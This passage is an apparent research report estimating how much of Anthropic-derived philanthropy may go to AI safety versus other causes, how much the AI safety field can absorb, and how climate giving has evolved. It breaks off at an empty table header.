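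About half of Coefficient's giving this year is for global health, so AI safety gets at most the other half. Employees who share Coefficient's outlook will probably also give much of their money to causes other than AI safety.

### Will staff favour safety or leave it to Anthropic?

AI staff may favour safety because they see the danger firsthand and understand the work better than most donors. Leif Wenar, the Stanford philosopher, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their money to improve their own industry. In the same article, Kat Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that newly rich people often know little about the problems charities work on. Anthropic's employees would have much less to learn about AI safety than about a cause such as malaria.

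AI safety groups also have a head start in fundraising. Karnofsky writes that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for groups that might review Anthropic's safety claims. Laura McGarry of the fundraising consultancy Graham-Pelton says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the charities best placed to benefit are those that already know the newly wealthy.

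Political donations are the clearest sign so far of what some employees care about. According to Transformer, employees had given $401,250 by March 2026 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom many AI safety donors support. These donations aren't charity, and they are tiny next to the staff's $100 billion in pledged and matching shares, but they suggest that at least some employees will spend their own money on AI policy.

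On the other hand, employees may feel that their employer already covers AI safety. Anthropic runs its own safety research, and someone who works on the problem all week might prefer to donate to something else. Business Today reports that Anthropic keeps this research inside the business because it has commercial value as well as public benefits, which gives the company a reason to keep funding it. An employee could reasonably decide to donate to a cause without a rich funder, such as wild animal welfare.

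This argument is weaker for work that Anthropic can't do itself. Independent groups that check Anthropic's safety claims need money from elsewhere, and so do groups campaigning for rules the company might dislike. But employees may not want to fund the campaigners. Transformer predicts that little of the money will reach the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. One critic expects most Anthropic donations to go to safety research similar to what AI companies already do. Such gifts would still count as AI safety giving in a comparison with climate philanthropy, even if they achieved less.

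Transformer interviewed outside experts, not Anthropic's staff, so its interviews can't show which attitude is more common. Jeff Kaufman accepted on his blog, jefftk, that employees might mainly want to fund other things. A reasonable middle estimate seems to be that a quarter of employees' money will go to AI safety. This is close to the adjusted 30% guess and well below Coefficient's share.

### What the founders have said

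Anthropic's founders have mostly linked their giving to inequality and disease. When Dario Amodei announced the 80% pledge in a letter, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Fore reported. In June he wrote that the main challenge in an economy transformed by AI would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits", according to Fortune (2026).

His sister named similar causes in May, when she told the Associated Press that Anthropic's success would probably lead to more philanthropic support for disease research and for sharing AI's benefits around the world (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*).

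These statements don't commit the founders to giving their money to any particular cause. Leaders of an AI company have good reasons to talk about cures and shared prosperity, which appeal to the public more easily than preventing catastrophes does. Still, Dario Amodei has been willing to make alarming predictions about AI, so it seems significant that he explained the pledge in terms of inequality.

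The history of Anthropic's founders gives mixed evidence about whether they will fund AI safety. Dario Amodei joined Giving What We Can as a student in 2010, when it had 42 other members, and Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also taken its pledge. That suggests a long-standing interest in effective giving, but in 2010 the group focused on poverty. The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from effective altruism. Still, the founders started the company largely because they were worried about AI safety, and it would be odd if none of their charitable money went to it.

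The founders' gifts so far give little indication of how much will go to AI safety. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts. This shows that the founders' interests go well beyond effective altruism's usual causes, but one gift of unknown size is almost no evidence of how they will divide $170 billion.

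The founders could greatly increase AI safety funding even if they gave most of their money to other causes. One percent of their pledge would be $1.7 billion, nearly as much as the main AI safety funders combined expect to give in 2026.

### What the company has funded

Anthropic has made four large commitments from its own money this year, worth $440 million in total. Canelakes gives the amounts.

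| Commitment | $ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Research Fund | 200 | Research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects |
| Claude Corps | 150 | Placing early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI |
| San Francisco Foundation | 50 | Grants to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 |
| Public First Action | 40 | Political advocacy for AI safeguards |

None of the first three is for AI safety in the strict sense. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists five priorities for the $200 million research fund: AI's effects in the workplace, helping people change jobs, income support for those who lose work, ways for workers to own part of AI's growth, and evidence on public investment. These are serious problems, but solving all of them could still leave AI systems dangerous.

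Claude Corps is further from AI safety. Anthropic pays the fellows and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free Claude credits, according to Fortune (2026). At 400 hosts, the grants total $4 million of the $150 million. The programme could help nonprofits a good deal, but it also introduces them to Anthropic's product.

The San Francisco money is ordinary local philanthropy. Its first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a toy programme run by firefighters.

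Public First Action is the only one of the four that works on AI safety. It backs candidates from both parties who support AI regulation. When Anthropic announced its first donation, it said the group's policy priorities included making AI companies more open about their models. With its second, Anthropic also stressed tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, partly to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. Anthropic's $40 million for the group doesn't count towards AI safety philanthropy because it is both company money and political spending.

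These commitments are small next to the Public Benefit Fund's $107 billion, and a $440 million record may be a poor guide to how such a large fund will spend its money. But the company's choices show what it considers suitable for charity, and they do not include strict AI safety.

### What the Public Benefit Fund might pay for

Anthropic's description of the Public Benefit Fund also suggests that the fund will focus on causes other than AI safety. The fund is supposed to support projects beyond what the business already does, and Anthropic counts its AI safety research as part of the business. Anthropic's main example of a problem the fund could address is AI's effect on jobs. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that "bolder approaches may be needed" than its $200 million research programme, The New Indian Express reported.

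One such approach would be to pay people harmed by AI directly. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, finds the research on cash payments encouraging but says it may be harder to identify who has been affected by AI. People can lose their jobs because of AI, a recession or a bad manager, and often because of a mix of these. She also thinks such payments should add to unemployment insurance and retraining, not replace them.

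Cash payments could use up the whole fund. At the 4 December share price, it would run out after giving $1,000 each to 107 million people. AI safety would receive money only if Anthropic set some aside.

The company hasn't ruled that out, and a large grant to an independent safety institute would fit its description of the fund well. But the plans are so vague that Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told the Associated Press it was "hard to talk about any of this", as Boston 25 News reports.

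The fund's grants might also count as corporate giving rather than philanthropy, because Anthropic owns the fund and ClimateWorks counts gifts from foundations and individuals. The classification makes little difference to AI safety funding if the fund gives the field only a small share of its money.

### Which other causes want the money?

Global health is AI safety's strongest competitor for the money, because effective altruists already fund it heavily and its charities have published evidence of their results. GiveWell's top charities provide malaria medicine, bed nets, vaccines and vitamin supplements. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work", KSL reports. So Coefficient, which knows both fields well, seems to expect much of the new money to go to global health.

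Peter Singer calls the Anthropic money a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, has published a series on how to use the windfall. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for more donations. Recipients need mobile phones to get the money, so GiveDirectly raised investment this year to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each.

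Animal welfare has fewer donors, and a modest share of Anthropic's money could completely change the field. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a funder of research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal causes. He has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees, but he thinks his relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more, because newly rich people will try to avoid everyone who wants their money.

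Science may appeal more to the founders. Several of them trained as scientists, and Daniela Amodei has mentioned disease research. Michael Moody, who studies philanthropy at Indiana University, says other funders will watch whether Anthropic's donors limit their research grants to AI. Grants for AI-assisted biology could be hard to classify as AI or non-AI research, but using an AI model to help find a cancer drug doesn't make AI safer.

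Advisers could influence the split as much as the donors' own interests do. Coefficient offers separate funds for AI safety, global health and animal welfare to people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. A busy employee could choose one fund or divide the money between several. Effective altruists try to give each dollar where it will do the most good, so they may spread their gifts more widely as they get richer. If the best AI safety projects already have enough money, the next dollar may do more good in global health.

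### Estimated cause shares

The table gives low, middle and high estimates of each group's cause share, the fraction of its grants that goes to AI safety. The broad sense of AI safety counts everything in the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, including biological and cyber defence. Neither the strict nor the broad sense includes help for people who lose their jobs to AI. Employees' donations and the company match share a row because the match follows the employees' choices.

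| Donor group | Estimate | Strict | Broad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and match | Low | 10% | 15% | Most leave safety to Anthropic and fund global health or animal welfare |
| | Middle | 25% | 35% | Close to the 30% longtermist guess, adjusted for biosecurity |
| | High | 50% | 65% | They favour AI safety at least as much as Coefficient does |
| Founders | Low | 5% | 10% | They focus on inequality and disease, as their statements suggest |
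| | Middle | 15% | 25% | AI safety is one of several large causes they support |
| | High | 40% | 50% | They come to see AI risk as their most urgent cause |
| Public Benefit Fund | Low | 0% | 0% | Payments to people and help for workers use all the money |
| | Middle | 5% | 10% | A few large grants go to safety nonprofits |
| | High | 20% | 30% | Outside safety work becomes one of its main programmes |
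| OpenAI Foundation | Low | 3% | 13% | AI resilience gets only June's $130 million out of $1 billion, a quarter of it for model safety |
| | Middle | 6% | 25% | AI resilience gets Manifund's estimate of $250 million, a quarter of it for model safety |
| | High | 25% | 50% | AI resilience gets half of all grants, and half of that is for model safety |

The percentages for Anthropic's donors are judgements based on little evidence. The percentages for the OpenAI Foundation start from published figures or Manifund's estimate, but the share for model safety is a guess.

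The strict estimates average 5%, 15% and 37% when weighted by the value of the three Anthropic blocks on 4 December. The founders affect these averages most because their block is the largest. Raising the share of their donations that goes to AI safety by ten percentage points would add $17 billion for the field over the life of the pledge, compared with $10 billion for the same change among employees.

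## Can AI safety groups accept and spend this much?

At the 4 December share price, 15% of Anthropic's charitable shares would be worth about $57 billion. AI safety groups couldn't spend that much quickly. To make good use of even $1 billion a year more than funders already plan for 2026, they would have to hire thousands of people, which would probably take until sometime between 2028 and 2030. They could reach that level sooner by spending more on computing. Some groups will also refuse part of the money because it comes from the companies they are supposed to watch.

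### How many people would $1 billion employ?

AI safety's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend in a year without a steep fall in quality, depends mostly on people. An unofficial count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people working full-time in the field, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. About 250 of them worked for AI companies or governments, which leaves at most about 860 for charitable donors to pay.

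The count is rough. It covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics and Chinese research groups. It also relies on guesses about staff numbers. A researcher at one university centre thought the true figure there was nearly double the estimate, while a researcher at another thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on relevant questions.

Each extra researcher costs much more than a salary, because research groups also pay for computing, offices and support staff. Recent grants suggest a total of about $300,000 to $1 million a year per person:

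- **Epoch AI** is roughly tripling its capacity with the help of its $68 million, three-year grant. It had about 25 staff in the 2025 count. If it grows to 75 and the grant covers its whole budget, each person will cost about $300,000 a year.
- **FAR.AI**, a nonprofit research laboratory, raised over $30 million in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about $1 million per researcher if it spends the money in one year, or $500,000 if it takes two. Some of the money is for events, fellowships and a governance team.
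- **Redwood Research** will receive about $35 million a year from Coefficient Giving. It had about 10 staff in the 2025 count, so even at $1 million each it would have to more than triple in size to spend the grant.

The table shows how many people a further $1 billion a year would have to employ at different costs.

| Annual cost per person | Extra people | Compared with the whole field in 2025 |
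|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 3,300 | 3 times as many |
| $500,000 | 2,000 | 1.8 times as many |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 0.9 times as many |

The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, though more thorough counting may explain part of the increase. The funders on Manifund's list already expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. Adding another $1 billion and sustaining that total of $2.85 billion every year would take about 5,700 people at $500,000 of spending per person. The field would reach that size in mid-2030 if it kept growing by 40% a year. At $1 million per person, it would need about 2,850 people and could reach that size by mid-2028.

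Matching climate giving would be far harder. To spend another $10 billion to $16.5 billion a year at $500,000 per person, AI safety groups would have to employ 20,000 to 33,000 more people.

### Where could the people come from?

Junior researchers are the easiest to find. AI safety fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. According to Coefficient Giving, the well-known MATS fellowship reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in the field. If every programme matched that rate, one year's fellows could fill most of the 2,000 posts in the middle row of the table.

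But junior researchers need supervision, and experienced researchers are much scarcer. AI tools may be making this shortage worse by doing more of the simpler work that junior staff used to learn on. Growing groups also struggle to find heads of operations, without whom they can't easily hire anyone else.

AI companies compete with AI safety groups for staff. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund offers engineers $250,000 to $350,000 a year, which is high for nonprofit work, but a charity can't offer shares. Someone who leaves an AI company may also give up unvested shares.

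Anthropic's listing could make it easier for some staff to leave, since someone who has sold several million dollars of shares can afford a lower salary. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. It also encourages the groups it funds to pay more, which could attract people from those companies. But if AI safety groups only outbid one another, higher pay would use up money without adding anyone to the field.

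### Can funders judge enough grants?

Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world were investigating AI safety grants full-time in March 2026. Manifund's headcounts for the funders it lists add up to about 140, but these include some operations and communications staff. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

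Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and could plausibly direct more than $100 million. At those rates, directing another $1 billion a year would take only 10 to 33 more grantmakers. But Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned, and Muehlhauser says the money the additional hires would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

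One reader, who had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. The reader named five groups that could each use another $10 million, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The reader asked why Coefficient couldn't find such groups if the fund's temporary evaluators could do so in a month or two.

Muehlhauser replied that some good groups want money from other funders, and others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Some were waiting for Coefficient to look at them again. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than answering applications.

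The reader seems right that established groups had room to grow. METR announced $71 million of new commitments in the six months to September, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. But the reader's five suggestions total $50 million, or 5% of an extra $1 billion. Most of the rest would have to go to groups that are still small or don't exist yet.

Very small projects can still struggle to find money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post from April 2026, argues that many fall below the large funders' size threshold or outside their networks. Grantmaking.ai later ran a $1 million round and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but only 33 projects received grants, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million, which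 would hardly affect how much the field can absorb.

Giving money away faster also strains the people who judge grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the upper end of its estimate. The head of the organisation that runs the fund said the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications evaluators recommended never received funding through it. The fund also withdrew one recommendation after learning that the recipient had made public statements the fund found objectionable.

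### How funders are trying to spend more

Coefficient is scaling up partly to prepare for new donors. It argues that groups need time to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same grant in two years.

Much of the increase comes from very large grants. Coefficient made most of its grants over $20 million for catastrophic risks in 2026. These include its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. That equals nearly half of what Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025. Grants of this size let each grantmaker distribute much more money in the same time, but they also make far more money depend on a single judgement. Because Resolution is new, Coefficient had to judge it mainly on its people and plans.

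Coefficient has also simplified its approvals. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for people to start new AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for a very early project, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million for expansion. *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress", so the programme includes talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for referring successful founders. The programme could create organisations large enough to use the new money, but it is too new to have shown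 that it can find enough good founders.

Coefficient still says staff time is its main limit. It has offered grantmaking fellowships through MATS, as MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes. In September it said it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. That is a little surprising for an organisation so short of staff, though it may have just finished a hiring round.

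BlueDot Impact's grants are small on average. In September, BlueDot took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers, and it now pays up to $200,000 to someone moving into full-time AI safety or biosecurity work. Its decisions take 12 days on average. By 1 November, it had recorded 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each. Giving away $1 billion at that average would take almost 140,000 grants. The programme is probably most valuable as a source of people for larger groups to hire.

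Lightcone Commons, the new pooled round, spreads the judging among 15 part-time evaluators. It also gives some invited people a budget to make grants immediately. Lightcone first expected to give $15 million to $25 million in its opening round but now expects to give about $45 million. It wants to hold rounds monthly instead of quarterly but has not yet done so. Recommendations were due around 23 October, but it had published no results by 1 November.

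### Could computing use the money instead?

Computing is probably the easiest way for AI safety groups to spend more without hiring, and Coefficient now encourages them to ask for larger computing budgets. If each of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count used an extra $500,000 of computing a year, the field would spend $300 million more. To spend an extra $1 billion a year, each would have to use more than $1.6 million. Nvidia's gift to British researchers is worth $50 million a year, or 5% of that $1 billion.

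A researcher who trains large models could easily use $1.6 million of computing. Many other researchers couldn't, because theoretical work needs little computing and policy work almost none. Someone also has to design each experiment and check the results.

AI agents could considerably raise the amount that safety groups can spend. If one researcher could supervise agents running dozens of experiments, money for computing would buy research much more directly, and the number of researchers would matter less. But experienced people would still have to decide which experiments were worth running and whether to trust the results, and they are already in short supply. For now, safety groups could plausibly spend a few hundred million dollars a year on computing, though nobody seems to have published a good estimate.

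### Should watchdogs take money from AI wealth?

Some groups that could spend the money may not want it. A nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models would look less independent if it relied on donations from people who own Anthropic shares.

This argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, responded that METR couldn't evaluate them impartially because its funding depends on Anthropic's success. He pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, which Bass calls the main funder of METR and many related groups. The same money supports the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, and Bass accused the center of spreading the fears that create demand for METR's work. He called for a congressional investigation.

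Protos did not verify these claims, and Bass overstates some of them. He says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but METR refuses money from AI companies. The companies do give it free use of their models for testing. He also suggests that METR's funders could fail if Anthropic did. But Coefficient was funding AI safety before Anthropic existed, with a fortune from Facebook.

Estimates of Moskovitz's stake vary widely. Bass put it at more than $7 billion, the most it could have been worth in May, based on a Forbes estimate that the foundation held up to 0.8% of Anthropic. Forbes' earlier estimate of $500 million implies about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion at the May share price. If the foundation owns 0.8%, its shares were worth about $16.5 billion on 4 December, more than all the assets in Good Ventures' latest available tax filing. Coefficient's future budget would then depend heavily on Anthropic,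 which would make Bass's criticism much stronger.

Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares, with "no personal benefit" to him. This addresses the suspicion that he is funding evaluators to enrich himself, but not Bass's main point, because a foundation with more valuable shares can make more grants, and its grantees may benefit. Alexander Berger added that the shares had not gone to Coefficient itself, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. That separation makes little difference if Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient's money.

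Direct gifts from Anthropic's employees could create a stronger conflict of interest. Someone who gives an evaluator $1 million might still own $10 million of Anthropic shares, and a damaging report could reduce the value of those shares. The evaluator would know this when it asked for another gift, even if the donor never mentioned it.

The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also takes none from governments or from political parties active in AI policy. Astralis therefore can't accept any of the roughly $100 billion in employees' pledged and matching shares. It has still grown quickly, so a funder can grow without this money. The rule doesn't appear to cover outside investors in AI companies, who also have money at stake.

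Coefficient gives away some of the shares that could bias it. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI safety or biosecurity, and in October it said that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in these companies. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets and has no role in AI policy. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have made hundreds of millions of dollars of such investments by the end of 2027.

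That rule makes sense for new investments, but it doesn't seem to have removed the older Anthropic stake, which Moskovitz said in September was still in his foundation. The rule is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy funding free of financial interests, and that reason applies at least as strongly to the older stake.

Defenders of these arrangements also point to the variety of donors. FAR.AI says having several funders helps keep its research independent, although one of them is a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Many of Coefficient's grantees want to get less than half of their money from any one source. If a group strictly limits each source to half, every new dollar from another donor allows it to accept another dollar from Coefficient. New donors could therefore increase what such groups can accept by more than the donors themselves give, but the groups would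 gain little independence if all their donors owned shares in the same company.

Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", TNW reports. But Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the new AI wealth. Berger's practical defence is still that governments move too slowly, and he notes that the American and British AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

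Donors could reduce the conflict by funding different groups. Astralis and donors without AI shares could pay for groups that test Anthropic's models or campaign for stricter laws, while Anthropic's employees paid for training and for research that doesn't judge their employer. Groups that test or campaign could then turn down gifts from Anthropic's employees with little loss of money to the field. But those groups would need enough other donors, and most AI safety money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2025, Coefficient directed just over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

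## What will climate giving do in the meantime?

AI safety groups will need years to grow enough to spend billions of dollars more, and climate giving may be much larger by then. It nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. If it doubled again by 2028, climate donors would give $23 billion to $37 billion a year. Growth will probably be slower, because American politics has turned against climate work and some of the largest donors are cutting back.

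### Climate giving since 2019

The table shows ClimateWorks' estimates in billions of dollars. Foundations have two columns because ClimateWorks revises its figures each year as more data comes in.

| Year | Foundations, first estimate | Foundations, latest estimate | Foundations and individuals | Change in the midpoint of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | no figure | 1.7 | 5–9 | |
| 2020 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6–10 | +14% |
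| 2021 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 7.5–12.5 | +25% |
| 2022 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.8–12.8 | +3% |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.3–15.8 | +22% |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.7–18.4 | +20% |

(ClimateWorks rounds the 2023 increase to 20%. It puts the rise in foundation giving in 2024 at 30%, although $6 billion is only 25% more than $4.8 billion. It may have rounded the $6 billion down or revised the 2023 figure.)

Foundation giving to climate has grown 2.6 times since 2020, or 27% a year, on ClimateWorks's latest figures. ClimateWorks describes this as a doubling, which over four years would be about 19% a year. The midpoint of the estimated range for total climate giving grew more slowly, from $8 billion to $15 billion, or 17% a year.

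Even 17% may be slightly too high. The 2020 total leaves out nearly $800 million that Jeff Bezos' climate fund announced late that year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Less Than 2 Percent of Global Giving Goes to Curb Climate Change* (2021). Adding all of it to 2020 would lower the growth rate to 14%.

Individual giving seems to have grown much more slowly than foundation giving. Subtracting the first foundation estimates from the midpoints leaves about $6 billion from individuals in 2020 and $9 billion in 2024, or growth of 10% a year. But the range for 2024 is almost $7 billion wide, so the estimation method could account for part of the $3 billion increase.

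Total climate giving hardly rose in 2022 because individuals gave less. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Giving Flatlined in 2022, but Foundation Giving Rose Slightly* (2023) reports that Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks blamed slow economic growth, high inflation and a poor year for shares. The estimated total of individual gifts of $50,000 or more fell from $500 million–$2 billion in 2021 to $200 million–$1.5 billion in 2022.

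Foundations' climate giving grew faster in 2022 than first reported. Inside Philanthropy (2023) described their 12% increase as a significant slowdown after a 45% rise in 2021, but the latest figures put the 2022 increase at 24%. ClimateWorks has raised its first estimates for 2020, 2021 and 2022 by between 10% and 21%. A similar revision would lift the 2024 figure for foundations from $6 billion to between $6.6 billion and $7.3 billion.

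### Did giving hold up in 2025 and 2026?

In an early reading for ClimateWorks, Menon and Dooley report that climate giving held firm or continued to rise in 2025. They relied on surveys and interviews, not a full count of grants. Randall Kempner, who runs the Climate Philanthropy Catalyst Coalition, told Bloomberg that climate giving may be in decline, in an article the Los Angeles Times carried as *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (2026). ClimateWorks probably has the better evidence about foundations, since many of them give it their data. Neither can say much yet about individuals, who supply at least half of the money.

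Donald Trump's return to office has made climate giving riskier in the United States. He has threatened to revoke the tax-exempt status of nonprofits he dislikes, and some donors now avoid subjects such as environmental justice and phasing out fossil fuels. Kempner said the "bark has been bigger than the bite" so far, but that donors are afraid. The threats may therefore have changed what donors fund more than how much they give.

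The loss of government support also makes some climate grants less useful. The Bezos Earth Fund committed more than $37 million to help electrify every American school bus by 2030. The federal government was also offering incentives for electric school buses at the time, but it has since delayed or halted that support. The fund's later grants for school buses came to only $6 million. Barely 1% of the country's school buses are electric.

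Some donors have become more confident again. *Meeting the Moment* (2025) describes how Founders Pledge's climate fund, which pools money from entrepreneurs and other donors, held back some larger grants in early 2025. That July, Congress cut support for renewable energy but kept tax credits for newer technologies and a federal clean energy loan programme. Founders Pledge then decided that the United States was still a good place to fund climate work. Its fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, more than half of everything it had ever granted, and plans to invest at least $40 million in 2026.

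### The largest climate donors

Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion by 2030, the largest philanthropic pledge ever made to fight global warming, but by June 2026 the Bezos Earth Fund had allocated only 28% of it. The fund gave $519 million in 2021, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* (2022). It gave $183 million in 2025 and expects to give at least $400 million this year.

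To meet its deadline, the fund would have to give about $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. Its executives say they are still committed to the target, but the Los Angeles Times reports no new plan for spending faster. Meeting the deadline would add roughly $1.3 billion a year to the fund's current giving, or about 9% of the midpoint estimate for all climate giving in 2024. Some of that would go to nature conservation and other work that ClimateWorks may not count as mitigation. The fund's record suggests that Anthropic's founders could give slowly even if they set themselves a deadline.

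Bill Gates has cut back too. His organisation Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme in March 2025. Founders Pledge, which describes Breakthrough as the largest funder of energy innovation policy, says it gave $3.5 million within a month so that former Breakthrough staff could continue some of the work.

Michael Bloomberg is still giving heavily to climate causes. *Experts highlight climate philanthropy as ‘strategic’ as Michael Bloomberg environmental giving reaches* (Giannotti, 2026) reports that he has committed more than $3 billion over the past decade, including nearly $270 million around the UN climate summit in November 2025. His foundation has also become an important funder of the UN's climate secretariat. UNFCCC's *Trust Fund for Supplementary Activities* (2026) lists $12.05 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies in the first half of 2026, which was 38% of the fund's income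 and more than any government paid in.

Other large donors have moved in both directions:

- **Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan** are winding down their climate grants.
- **Christopher Hohn**, a British hedge fund manager, has stopped funding American green groups through his foundation, although he may still fund climate work elsewhere.
- **Sergey Brin**, a co-founder of Google, and **Steve Ballmer**, a former chief executive of Microsoft, have quietly increased their climate giving in recent years.
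- **MacKenzie Scott**, Bezos' former wife, gave more than $1 billion to environmental groups in 2025, much more than in earlier years.

Scott's gifts alone were more than five times what the Bezos Earth Fund gave that year. They may not all count as mitigation, since environmental groups also do other work, and ClimateWorks would spread any multi-year gifts over their terms. Still, the known increases seem large enough to offset the known cuts. The Earth Fund's $183 million was about 3% of what foundations gave to climate in 2024, so even a famous donor can fall behind without changing the total much.

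### How much would adaptation add?

Adding adaptation would raise the 2024 total for climate giving by only 5% to 7%, to between $12.6 billion and $19.3 billion. *Foundation funding for climate change adaptation and resilience 2025* (Hitt, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2025) found that foundations gave about $870 million to help people cope with climate change in 2024, up from $400 million in 2021, $555 million in 2022 and $790 million in 2023.

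These adaptation figures are probably too low, because they cover only 40 foundations and no individual donors. They also depend a good deal on the Gates Foundation, which committed $1.4 billion between 2022 and 2025 to help small farmers adapt. Spread evenly, that would be $350 million a year, or as much as 40% of the 2024 total.

Adaptation giving grew by an average of 30% a year from 2021 to 2024, but by only 10% in 2024. It would reach $1.3 billion in 2028 if it kept growing at 10% a year, or $2.5 billion at 30%. A cut by the Gates Foundation could easily keep it below $1.3 billion.

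Some funders used to worry that adaptation would take money away from cutting emissions. Mountford told the Packard Foundation that the two can complement each other, because adaptation brings in donors who care mainly about health, food or development. Foundations gave more to both between 2021 and 2024, which fits her view so far, but funding for cutting emissions might have grown faster without adaptation.

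### Will AI wealth also raise climate giving?

People who became rich from AI have given very little to climate so far. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned a climate round of $2 million to $4 million, and Elon Musk's foundation gave $5.4 million for a carbon removal prize in 2024. Google DeepMind contributed corporate money as one of four funders of $1.7 million in grants, which Climate Change AI (2026) announced in April for 12 projects that use AI to study or respond to climate change. Together these total at most about $11 million, less than 0.1% of a year's climate giving.

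The Anthropic fortunes could add more, but probably wouldn't raise the climate total much. At the 4 December price, paying out 5% of the three blocks of Anthropic shares each year would provide about $19 billion annually. If climate received 2.1% of that, its share of worldwide giving, climate groups would get about $400 million a year, which would raise the 2024 total by 2% to 3%.

Even that could be too generous. Anthropic's founders have talked about inequality and disease, not climate. Many of its employees probably prefer causes with fewer donors than climate has.

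AI could do more for climate giving by making existing climate donors richer. Bezos and Scott owe their fortunes to Amazon, Brin to Google and Ballmer to Microsoft. All three companies sell AI services and own stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI or both. If AI pushes up their share prices, these donors can give more without any change in their interests. But Zuckerberg is leaving climate giving even though Meta is also a large AI company, so richer donors may not give more. A crash in AI shares could produce another year like 2022, and climate giving would probably fall along with AI safety giving, though by less.

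Data centres' heavy electricity use might also persuade some AI donors to fund climate work. Menon and Dooley list data centres, electric vehicles and air conditioning as reasons why clean electricity needs much more funding. But the International Energy Agency expects cooling to add more electricity demand than data centres by 2030, according to Mountford. No major AI donor seems to have made a large climate grant because of data centres so far. Some climate money is even going to AI, as the Bezos Earth Fund now has a programme on using AI for climate and nature.

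### Two target lines for 2028

How much AI safety giving would be needed in 2028 depends heavily on what climate donors do. The lower line in the table assumes they give the same number of dollars as in 2024, and the upper line assumes they give twice as many. Both leave out adaptation.

| Climate giving in 2028 | Foundations, $ billion | Foundations and individuals, $ billion | Midpoint, $ billion |
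|---|---|---|---|
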